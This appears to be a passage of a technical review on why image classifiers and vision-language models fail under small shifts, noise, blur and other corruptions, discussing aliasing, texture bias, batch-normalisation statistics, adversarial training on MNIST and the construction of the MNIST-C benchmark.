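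A second test avoids this problem by leaving the photographs at their normal size. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 centre-cropped photographs and scored how typical each one was by averaging the correlations between ResNet-50's final features for the photograph and those for the ten most similar training images. Shifting the crop by one pixel almost never changed the answer for the most typical photographs, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. The pattern was similar for all three networks tested, although the typicality scores came only from ResNet-50.

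This result is strong evidence that familiarity matters, but it is a correlation. Networks tend to be more confident about typical images, and a confident answer is harder to change. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence also predicts how stable the other networks are, though less well than typicality does.

They trace the problem to photographer's bias, people's tendency to put their subject in the middle of the picture at a convenient size. They marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures are centred close-ups of the face. Statistical tests on the other ImageNet categories also showed biased positions and sizes.

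The bias helps explain why data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images, had not solved the problem. The networks had trained on random crops, so they had often seen the same photograph at slightly different positions. But a network can fit these crops by being stable only for centred close-ups, because training doesn't penalize it for being unstable when the object is small and distant. MNIST, with its carefully centred digits, is an extreme case of the same bias.

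### Realistic shifts and two measures of stability

By 2024, training sets had grown so much that some researchers expected the problem to disappear by itself. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this with realistic shifts, which imitate a slight turn of the camera. They resized each ImageNet photograph to 256×256 pixels and showed the network a 224×224 window of it. Moving the window by one pixel removes a row or column of pixels on one side and adds one on the other. They drew 1,000 photographs at random from those in which the main object stays inside every possible window.

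Write I for an image, Δ for a shift, T(I, Δ) for the shifted image and f for the network's output. The expression in square brackets below is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Shifman and Weiss used two measures:

- Consistency is the average of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))] over images and random shifts. It is the probability that a random allowed shift leaves the output unchanged.
- Worst-case shift robustness is the average over images of the minimum of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))] over all allowed shifts. It is the share of images whose output no allowed shift can change. Shifman and Weiss call it adversarial robustness.

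With a limit of one pixel, there are eight possible shifts, counting diagonals. If only one of the eight changes the output for an image, that image counts as 7/8 towards consistency but as 0 towards worst-case robustness. Worst-case robustness can therefore never be higher than consistency. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct, so a network that gave every image the same label would score 100% on both.

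Shifman and Weiss also defined the output in two ways. The first is the class label, and the second is the result of a retrieval test that uses the network's internal representation of the photograph to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class. They included retrieval because many applications now use a large model's representations directly, for tasks other than classifying images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

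The models included ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, all trained on ImageNet with labels. OpenCLIP had trained on two billion pairs of images and captions. DINOv2 had trained on a very large collection of images without labels. It is a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others, instead of sliding filters across the image. The results for one-pixel shifts, in per cent, were:

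| Model | Accuracy | Label, consistency | Label, worst case | Retrieval, consistency | Retrieval, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 78.3 | 96.1 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

A one-pixel shift could change the image that DINOv2 retrieved for about 38% of photographs, but it could change DINOv2's class label for only about 7%. The paper's abstract says that one pixel can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images, but this figure refers to retrieval, not class labels.

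Retrieval is a very strict test. All 1,300 candidates belong to the same class, so several may be almost equally similar to the photograph, and a tiny change in the representation can put a different one first. In one of Shifman and Weiss's examples, the image retrieved for a photograph of a baby with a lens cap changed as the window moved, giving four different images that all resembled the original. The test shows whether the order of the candidates changed, but not how far the representation moved. The rate of changes also depends on the photographs. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, moving the window by one pixel could change DINOv2's retrieval for 25% of images.

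The label results are more encouraging, but they come from clear photographs with the whole object in view. DINOv2's labels were less stable on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs unusually hard for classifiers. Larger shifts also changed more labels. When the window could move by up to nine pixels in each direction, at least one shift changed DINOv2's label for 16% of the ordinary photographs and ResNet-50's for 30%. A random shift in that range still left DINOv2's label unchanged 96% of the time and ResNet-50's 92% of the time.

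The failures are concentrated in a minority of images. If each of the eight one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's retrieval result independently and at the average rate, about 27% of photographs would keep the same result under all eight, but 62% actually do. This fits the earlier finding that typical photographs are almost immune to shifts while unusual ones are fragile.

The comparison gives little evidence that data alone solves the problem. ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on all four measures. OpenCLIP's labels were slightly less stable than ResNet-50's, though Shifman and Weiss used a different kind of final classifier to score OpenCLIP's accuracy. But the models differ in architecture, size, training data and training method, so the table cannot show which of these caused the differences in stability.

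As the window moved steadily across a photograph, DINOv2's probability for the correct class rose and fell in regular waves. Shifman and Weiss attribute the waves to the way the model divides the image into non-overlapping patches. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, explain that cutting an image into patches p pixels wide is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of p. Replacing a CNN with a vision transformer therefore does not remove the sampling problem.

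Michaeli and Soudry also measured XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers, on ImageNet. Under random circular shifts, the smallest version's prediction stayed the same 83.7% of the time and a larger version's 91.4%. They then tested circular shifts of up to six pixels in each direction and counted an image as correct only if none of them caused an error. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smallest version and from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger one.

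Circular shifts create an unnatural seam where opposite edges of the photograph meet, so Michaeli and Soudry also tested realistic shifts and shifts by fractions of a pixel. How models rank may depend on the kind of shift. Among the standard models, a plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under realistic shifts but did better than the three more CNN-like designs under fractional shifts.

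DINOv2 looks almost perfectly stable in a different test. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a simple classifier on DINOv2's features to assign each part of a photograph to a class. The paper shifted the photographs circularly, shifted the resulting features back and compared the predicted regions with the true ones. The overlap score was 0.762 without the shift and 0.760 with it. The paper suggests that training the classifier on enough data averages out the influence of position.

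This doesn't contradict Shifman and Weiss. An average score over a data set can stay the same while some individual answers improve and others get worse. Also, the researchers could undo the shift in the feature map, so it was probably a whole number of patches, and a shift of that size causes no aliasing.

### Shifts in vision-language models

The most recent measurements concern vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images circularly left and right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels. The questions came from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions about photographs that earlier models often answered incorrectly. Each question has a few fixed answers, such as yes and no, so rewording an answer does not count as changing it.

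| Model | Shifted copies with a changed answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% |

The two columns show 100% minus consistency and 100% minus worst-case shift robustness. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions on only 560 images, and newer models have since replaced both, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

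LLaVA-1.5 was the most stable model in the table, but this may be partly due to its preprocessing. It shrinks every image to 336×336 pixels, whereas the other images in the experiment could be up to 1,024 pixels wide. Shrinking an image of that width reduces a 16-pixel shift to about 5 pixels.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but no after a circular shift of two pixels. Rosenfeld and colleagues plotted the probability of the answer against the size of the shift and found large swings rather than small movements around 50%.

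Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found similar rates in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-2B. They used 3,500 images from another question set, SEED-Bench, and repeated the experiment four times with different images. Circular shifts changed 6.2% of individual answers, and 16.8% of images had at least one changed answer.

Of the 27,944 answers to shifted images, 694 changed from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, a net loss of 76 correct answers, or less than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Because the changes mostly cancelled out, a test that reported only accuracy would have missed nearly all of the instability.

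The model's internal representation moved very little. For shifts, Wani and colleagues found that it moved on average about 4% of the typical distance between unrelated images. This suggests that many answers changed because of small movements near a decision boundary, unlike in the butterfly example.

Larger models were no more stable overall. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL changed at least one answer on 38% of images, and the 8-billion version did so on 40%. For Google's Gemma-3, the share rose from 47% at 4 billion parameters to 67% at 12 billion. These figures cover rotations, rescaling and misleading text written on the image as well as shifts, so they do not show how the effect of shifts alone changes with model size.

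A vision-language model has an image network, a language model and a component that connects them, and any of the three could cause a changed answer. So these experiments show how often users might encounter the problem, but they are poor evidence about aliasing.

Larger changes in position can also affect accuracy. *CIVET* (2025) placed a single object in each cell of a 9×9 grid and asked vision-language models about its properties. Their accuracy varied considerably from cell to cell.

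### Sensitivity maps for displaced digits

Researchers can control where an MNIST digit appears in both training and test images. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) placed the digits in a 40×40-pixel black frame, which left room to move them up to 10 pixels in any direction without cropping them.

For each test digit, he measured the Euclidean distance between the network's scores for the centred version and its scores for each shifted version, then divided it by the median distance between digits of different classes. A result of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a result of 1 means it changed the scores as much as switching to a digit of another class typically would. Plotting the results for all 441 positions gives a translation-sensitivity map, and averaging them by distance from the centre gives a curve for comparing networks.

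Kauderer-Abrams trained five small CNNs with one or two convolutional layers and zero to two max-pooling layers. He trained each on 50,000 centred digits and separately on 50,000 shifted ones, which he made by randomly shifting 12,500 of the centred digits four times each. Keeping the two sets the same size was a good precaution, because any advantage of the shifted set could not come from having more images. The shifted set also contained fewer different examples of handwriting.

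All five networks were far less sensitive to shifts after training on shifted digits. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was more stable than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Deeper networks were more stable when trained on shifted digits, but the number of layers made no consistent difference when the training digits were centred.

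A second experiment used networks with four convolutional layers and two pooling layers, with filters either three or five pixels wide. The larger filters gave somewhat more stable results, but the training data again mattered much more. Kauderer-Abrams concludes that augmentation is the most important factor and architecture is secondary.

The conclusion holds for the architectures he compared, but these did not include the most relevant alternative, a network with global average pooling. The five networks in the first experiment all ended in a fully connected layer with position-specific weights. The experiment therefore shows that adding convolutional or pooling layers does not compensate for such a final layer, but it does not show that architecture in general is unimportant. Because it tested the networks on the same ten classes and roughly the same range of shifts as the augmented training,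 it also cannot show whether they had learned to tolerate shifts in general or only shifts of digits.

Vision transformers can also be sensitive to large displacements. In *Translution* (2025), a standard transformer was highly accurate on digits fixed at the centre of an 84×84-pixel frame but much less accurate when their location varied. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to the position codes that such transformers add to each patch, which make location part of the representation.

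### Learning an object in one place and recognising it elsewhere

People can usually recognise a new object anywhere in their field of view after learning it in one place. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021) calls this ability online translation invariance. The paper distinguishes it from the invariance that ordinary augmentation produces, where a network recognises dogs at every position in an image because its training set showed dogs at every position.

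They extended their earlier experiment with VGG16 to AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a version of VGG16 with batch normalization, a step that standardises the outputs of each layer. They also tried two modified networks. The objects came from five sets with ten classes each: digits, Japanese characters, clothing, computer-rendered everyday objects, and three-dimensional shapes with one picture per class. Each object was 50×50 pixels on a black canvas of 224×224. During training the object was always at the middle of the left edge, and every network reached at least 95% accuracy there.

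Biscione and Bowers then tested the networks on the training objects, placed all over the canvas. Only the position was new, so an error could not mean that the network had failed to generalise to new examples of a class.

Most of the networks trained from random weights failed. AlexNet and ordinary VGG16 did no better than guessing, on average, for all five sets of objects. In most networks, accuracy was high at the trained position and dropped after a short displacement, as expected from position-specific final weights. Batch normalization helped slightly but consistently. DenseNet-121 was the exception, with high accuracy on most of the sets. Biscione and Bowers do not know why, but they suggest that giving each layer access to the earlier layers and the input image may help.

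ResNet-50's failure is harder to explain because the network already uses global average pooling. Its accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, which suggests that its strides were responsible. But VGG16 also subsamples its feature maps five times, and it reached about 98% accuracy when Biscione and Bowers gave it global average pooling. Strides alone therefore don't predict the failure, and Biscione and Bowers don't explain why the two networks differ. Padding may have contributed, since the objects touched the edge of the canvas at the trained position but not at most of the others.

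Every network did better if it was first trained on ImageNet. In a follow-up with VGG16 and 26 handwritten letters, accuracy across the canvas was 84% with ImageNet training and 5% without it, compared with 3.8% for random guessing. The benefit was smaller for complicated objects such as the computer renderings.

Biscione and Bowers suspected that ImageNet training had helped because its random crops move objects around the frame. A network also learns many visual features from ImageNet, which could have helped too, so they tested their idea by replacing ImageNet with simple datasets of their own, with objects placed at random across the canvas. They then trained the network on different objects at the left edge only, and in most cases it recognised these new objects far from that edge. After training on letters in all positions and then on digits in one position, for example, VGG16 recognised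 96.8% of the digits across the canvas.

The choice of the first set mattered. Complicated objects prepared a network well for simple ones, but the reverse often failed, and the ten single pictures prepared it poorly for anything else. To see whether the networks had not learned the invariance or had learned it and lost it again, Biscione and Bowers measured it directly in the penultimate layer:

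I(θ) = (T(θ) − U(θ)) / (1 − U(θ))

T(θ) is the average similarity between the network's representations of an object at the left edge and of the same object after a displacement θ. U(θ) is the average similarity between different objects under the same displacement. Subtracting U(θ) is necessary because some untrained networks represent all images almost identically, which would otherwise look like perfect invariance. A value of 1 means that a displaced object has the same representation as the original, and 0 means that the two representations are no more similar than those of different objects.

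Before training, the value was almost always below 0.2. After the networks trained on one set of objects in all positions, it averaged 0.83 for the other sets, which they had never trained on. The networks had thus learned something about displacement that carried over to new objects.

This may be compatible with Azulay and Weiss's argument that networks learn invariance only for images similar to their training set, because the two experiments used very different standards. Biscione and Bowers tested isolated objects from a few classes on black canvases and averaged the scores, while Azulay and Weiss counted every changed answer on cluttered photographs from 1,000 classes. A network could recognise most objects across the canvas and still occasionally change its answer when one moves by a pixel.

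In a further experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas for the first stage of training VGG16. They showed two letters in each area, so objects appeared everywhere but no letter appeared in more than one area. The network recognised the letters only in their own areas and did not transfer any invariance to digits. Training with some object at each position is therefore not enough to produce invariance.

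When they instead left one quarter of the canvas empty and showed all the letters in the rest, the network generalised only partly to the empty quarter, with large differences between letters. In another variant, 25 letters appeared everywhere and the Z only in the upper right quarter. The network did not recognise the Z anywhere else, because no training example outside that quarter was a Z.

Later training can also destroy the invariance. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on the computer-rendered objects in all positions until they reached at least 95% accuracy, then continued training them on the same objects at the left edge only. Accuracy across the whole canvas then fell to 79.56%. Because the objects were the same throughout, unfamiliar shapes cannot explain the drop. Biscione and Bowers attribute it to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites weights needed for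 an earlier skill.

The similarity measurements support this explanation. Similarity in the penultimate layer fell after the second stage, so the damage extended beyond the final classification weights. In Biscione and Bowers's earlier work with VGG16 alone, similarity there fell to the level of an untrained network when the second set was complicated. Because the second stage could change every layer in these experiments, the results do not show how much of the invariance would survive if the early layers stayed fixed.

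## Experiments on why noise, blur and clutter cause errors

A classifier that is perfectly invariant to shifts could still fail on a noisy or foggy image, because noise, blur and fog change the values of the filter responses, while a shift only moves them.

The earlier example of a two-pixel bar in a row of eight pixels shows the difference. The small network subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, then applies a ReLU and global averaging. If the filter wraps around the edge, the network is exactly invariant to circular shifts, yet every corruption below changes its output.

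| Image | Pixels | After the filter and ReLU | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1/8 |
| One bright speck | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 | 1/4 |
| Blur over three pixels | 0 ⅓ ⅔ ⅔ ⅓ 0 0 0 | 0 ⅓ ⅓ 0 0 0 0 0 | 1/12 |
| Haze that lifts black to ½ | ½ ½ 1 1 ½ ½ ½ ½ | 0 0 ½ 0 0 0 0 0 | 1/16 |

The speck could be noise or clutter. It has an edge, so the filter correctly responds to it, but averaging the responses removes the information about which edge belonged to the object. Whether such changes cause errors depends on which patterns a trained network relies on, and researchers have tested this in several ways.

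### Adding one spatial frequency at a time

Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added faint stripes to test images and measured classifiers' error rates. Each stripe pattern was a wave of a single frequency and direction, always at the same overall strength. They repeated the test for many frequencies and directions to map which waves cause a classifier to make errors.

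Networks with ordinary training were highly sensitive to waves added to the images at all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves cut accuracy on ImageNet to below 30%, and stronger ones cut it to below 10%, although the objects remained recognisable.

Yin and colleagues also measured which frequencies each corruption changes. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, but photographs are concentrated in the low ones, so noise is stronger relative to the image at high frequencies. Blur also mainly affects high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low ones.

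This suggests that a network limited to low frequencies should cope better with noise and blur but worse with fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with a fixed filter in front of them. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies and a high-pass filter removes low ones. The test images came from CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

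| Test images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise (random grain) | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Low contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

The low-pass results fit the prediction for all four corruptions. The high-pass filter lowered every score and, as expected, lowered them most under noise and blur. On ImageNet, however, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% in fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% at low contrast. Training on noisy images had a similar effect to the low-pass filter. It improved results on noise but lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 71.9% on CIFAR-10-C.

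Networks use fine detail because it helps predict the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. The classifiers were about 50% accurate when only high-frequency detail remained, which people can barely see, and over 30% accurate when the pictures looked like blobs of colour.

A further experiment showed that the frequencies a corruption changes do not alone determine how a network will handle it. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on real fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the harshest. The noise matched fog only in average strength, not in how the waves line up or how fog reduces the contrast of the scene behind it. Yin and colleagues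 suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the information in photographs is in the low ones.

Sensitivity to an added wave does not prove that a network needs information at that frequency. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) lists studies that instead removed frequencies from the image to see how much accuracy fell.

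### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) described the fragile detail as texture, meaning a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues. One showed a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four CNNs sorted the images into 16 categories. All four networks had correctly recognised both source pictures for every image.

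Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG16 17.2%. These percentages exclude all other answers, which were common because many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that ImageNet encourages the use of texture. They tested BagNets, modified ResNets that can use only small patches of the image and cannot relate distant parts to each other. With patches of 9×9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They then created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. On this set, the BagNet's top-five accuracy was only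 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet chose the shape in 81% of the conflicts, up from 22%, so the texture bias is not built into the architecture. Training on both versions of ImageNet also reduced errors on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet test set. The mean corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, fell from 76.7 to 69.3, even though the training set contained none of these corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues explain that rain, snow and noise easily distort local textures but leave the overall shape fairly stable.

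Blur does not fit this explanation well, because it removes texture but largely preserves the outline, so it should do less harm to a network that relies on shape. When Geirhos and colleagues blurred the test images by removing high frequencies, the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet did worse than the ordinary one. They suggest that paintings contain unusually strong fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

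Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the conflict experiment:

- The texture also carried colour and pieces of the other object's outline.
- It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from all positions.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

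The second objection also suggests that clutter could cause errors because background patterns contribute to the same totals as patterns on the object. The evidence for this is indirect. Mu and Gilmer added zigzags and dotted lines to digits for MNIST-C but did not test why these cause errors.

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test that weakens one cue at a time. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shapes, such as the parts of an object, with a 6×6 grid. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 images. The table shows how much of their original accuracy they kept, in per cent:

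| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. However, by their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the 6×6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The large gap between the two columns may therefore partly reflect how much of each cue was removed.

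The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with the overall shape of an object, and Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 with basic training performs much better when overall shape is disrupted than when local detail is. In both studies, the network depends heavily on small patterns, which noise can damage whether they are called texture or local shape.

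The link from shape bias to robustness is weaker. Burgert and colleagues cite Mummadi and colleagues (2021), who reported that stylised training images may improve robustness independently of any shape bias. They also cite Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that neither kind of bias reliably predicted how well a network generalises. The benefit that Geirhos and colleagues found may therefore come from the variety of the repainted images.

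The cues a network uses also depend on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, where classes such as fields look like textures.

### Activation statistics that no longer fit

Another explanation, which involves batch normalisation, is that the useful patterns are still present in a corrupted image but reach the later layers at the wrong strength. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean from the responses in each feature map and divides the result by their standard deviation. During training, the network calculates these statistics from the current batch of images. After training, it uses stored values from the training set. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) notes that the batch and stored values normally agree almost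 exactly.

A corruption can break this agreement. Suppose a map's responses had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and haze halves them all, as it halved the response to the bar. Normalising with the stored values then gives a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the responses follow a bell curve, only about 2% of them are above zero and pass through a ReLU that follows, compared with half in training. Normalising with the mean and standard deviation of the hazy images would undo the change.

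Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, kept all the weights of a trained ResNet-50 and replaced only its stored statistics with new ones, calculated from unlabelled images with the same corruption. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, and the mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2. All 25 networks they took from a standard software library improved.

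Because the weights stayed the same, the extra correct answers must have come from features that the network already had. ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean photographs correctly, so the new statistics recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the corruptions. This supports a more modest claim than Schneider and colleagues' conclusion that the changed means and variances explain most of the loss.

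Schneider and colleagues also measured how much each corruption changed the statistics, and larger changes came with more errors. Within a single type of corruption, the size of the change predicted accuracy to within one or two percentage points. This is weaker evidence about the cause than the replacement experiment, because a harsher corruption also destroys more information. The size of the change still predicted errors after they had corrected the statistics.

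In a control experiment, the researchers mixed all the corruptions and severities before calculating a new mean and variance. The error rate barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%. This fits the explanation, since a single mean and variance cannot suit both foggy and noisy images.

Batch normalisation is not the root of the problem, because two versions of ResNet-50 without it did only slightly better than the ordinary network, with mean corruption errors of 72.0 and 72.4, and much worse than the corrected one. Schneider and colleagues suspect that corruptions move the activations in these networks too, but that this is harder to correct without stored statistics.

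The explanation also works poorly for unusual but uncorrupted photographs. With new statistics, the error rate stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, the set of especially hard photographs, and fell only from 78.2% to 76.0% on ObjectNet, another difficult set. Schneider and colleagues infer that the learned features are the main problem for these photographs.

The frequencies that harm a network depend on how it normalises its responses as well as on its filters. *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms* (2020) examined networks with two sets of batch normalisation layers, a main set for ordinary training images and an auxiliary set for strongly altered ones. The networks were highly sensitive to high-frequency waves when they used the main set, but more robust overall when they used the auxiliary set.

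### Pixel thresholds learned on MNIST

It is hard to see exactly which rule a network has learned from photographs, but MNIST is simple enough to make one such rule visible. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarially perturbed images. On MNIST, the perturbations could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

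They then compared the filters of two such networks with those of an ordinary one. The adversarially trained networks used only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer, and each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter cannot detect an edge or a corner. It only multiplies each pixel x by a constant α, and with the constant β and the ReLU the result is

max(0, αx − β)

This is zero for every pixel darker than β/α, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) later found many such one-weight filters in another adversarially trained MNIST network.

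Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes nearly all changes of up to 0.3 because MNIST images are almost pure black and white. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. When they added this rounding step to an ordinary CNN, without adversarial training, a strong attack caused errors on at most 11.4% of the images.

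Mu and Gilmer use thresholding to explain why adversarially trained networks did badly on MNIST-C. A threshold of 0.5 erases a change of 0.3 to a black background. But if brightness or fog raises the background to 0.6, both the background and the strokes exceed the threshold, so the whole image turns white. An edge filter would still detect the difference of 0.4 between them. The network that Mu and Gilmer trained with Madry and colleagues' method classified 44.64% of the brightened digits correctly, compared with 97.32% for Conv1.

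Mu and Gilmer write that the network thresholds its input at about 0.5, citing *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, however, 0.5 is the cut-off Schott and colleagues chose for their own rounding step. Madry and colleagues found three copies of the image with different thresholds.

Schott and colleagues compared the two approaches under many attacks. In one test the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, and in another it could change pixels by any amount but had to change as few as possible.

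| Network | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy with changes of up to 0.3 | Median number of changed pixels needed for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 99.1% | 0% | 9 |
| CNN with rounded input | 98.5% | 64% | 11 |
| Adversarially trained CNN | 98.8% | 88% | 4 |

Rounding explains much, but not all, of the resistance to small changes. Madry and colleagues also tried to build the features of their robust networks into another network by hand, but an attack fooled it on every test image. One likely reason is that a single ReLU blocks changes only in dark pixels, while rounding also blocks them in bright ones.

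The last column shows that the learned protection is narrow. The adversarially trained network needed fewer changed pixels to fail than the ordinary one, probably because its training never included a pixel that switched from black to white. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that rounding has its own drawback, because it can make two images identical even when people label them differently.

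Thresholding is a plausible explanation for the failures on brightness and fog, but Mu and Gilmer did not test it. A direct test would brighten the background in small steps and check whether accuracy collapses when the background passes the learned thresholds. Mu and Gilmer's other results suggest that thresholding is not the only possible cause, because a capsule network that they did not class as adversarially trained also did poorly, scoring 19.67% on brightness and 16.31% on fog.

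### A common cause of errors under shifts and corruptions

Yin and colleagues suggest that networks lack robustness because nothing in their training requires it. A network can use any property that predicts the label in the training images, even one that a small change to the image would destroy. They cite an experiment on a version of MNIST in which the position of one pixel revealed the label. Networks trained on it did poorly without that pixel. Geirhos and colleagues similarly call texture a possible "shortcut".

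Several of the failures under shifts have the same explanation. Training did not penalize a rule that later failed, just as training on clean MNIST digits does not penalize a rule that needs a black background. Kayhan and van Gemert's network relied on the height of the coloured blocks, and Biscione and Bowers's VGG16 recognised the letter Z only where it had appeared in training. Because of photographer's bias, networks can also score well while being stable only for large, centred objects.

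However, the idea can be used to explain almost any error after the fact. It is testable only if researchers first identify the unreliable feature and then change how well it predicts the label. Stylized-ImageNet comes closest to such a test, since removing the link between texture and class changed which cue the network used. But the repainting also made the images more varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in robustness came from the change of cue.

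Some errors have causes other than the choice of features. Aliasing can make a network's response to a reliable pattern unstable, and outdated normalisation statistics can cause errors even when the features are still usable.

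## How the MNIST-C test set was built

Mu and Gilmer of Google released MNIST-C in June 2019. They modelled it on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*. ImageNet-C contains photographs altered with 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Until then, MNIST had no standard corrupted version, although many researchers still used it to test new methods quickly and to study adversarial perturbations.

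### From 31 candidates to 15

Mu and Gilmer collected 31 candidates from earlier work on robustness and image processing. Each had an adjustable severity, and they looked for a setting at which networks made errors but people could still read the digit. They then trained CNNs on various combinations of the 31 corruptions and compared the results. If two corruptions affected accuracy in nearly the same way, they probably exposed the same weakness, and there was little point in keeping both. The final 15 had to meet four criteria:

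- Non-triviality: the corruption lowers the accuracy of various models.
- Semantic invariance: a person still sees the same digit.
- Realism: the corruption could plausibly occur in practice, without an attacker.
- Breadth: the set covers many kinds of change and avoids near-duplicates, both in how they look and in how they affect models.

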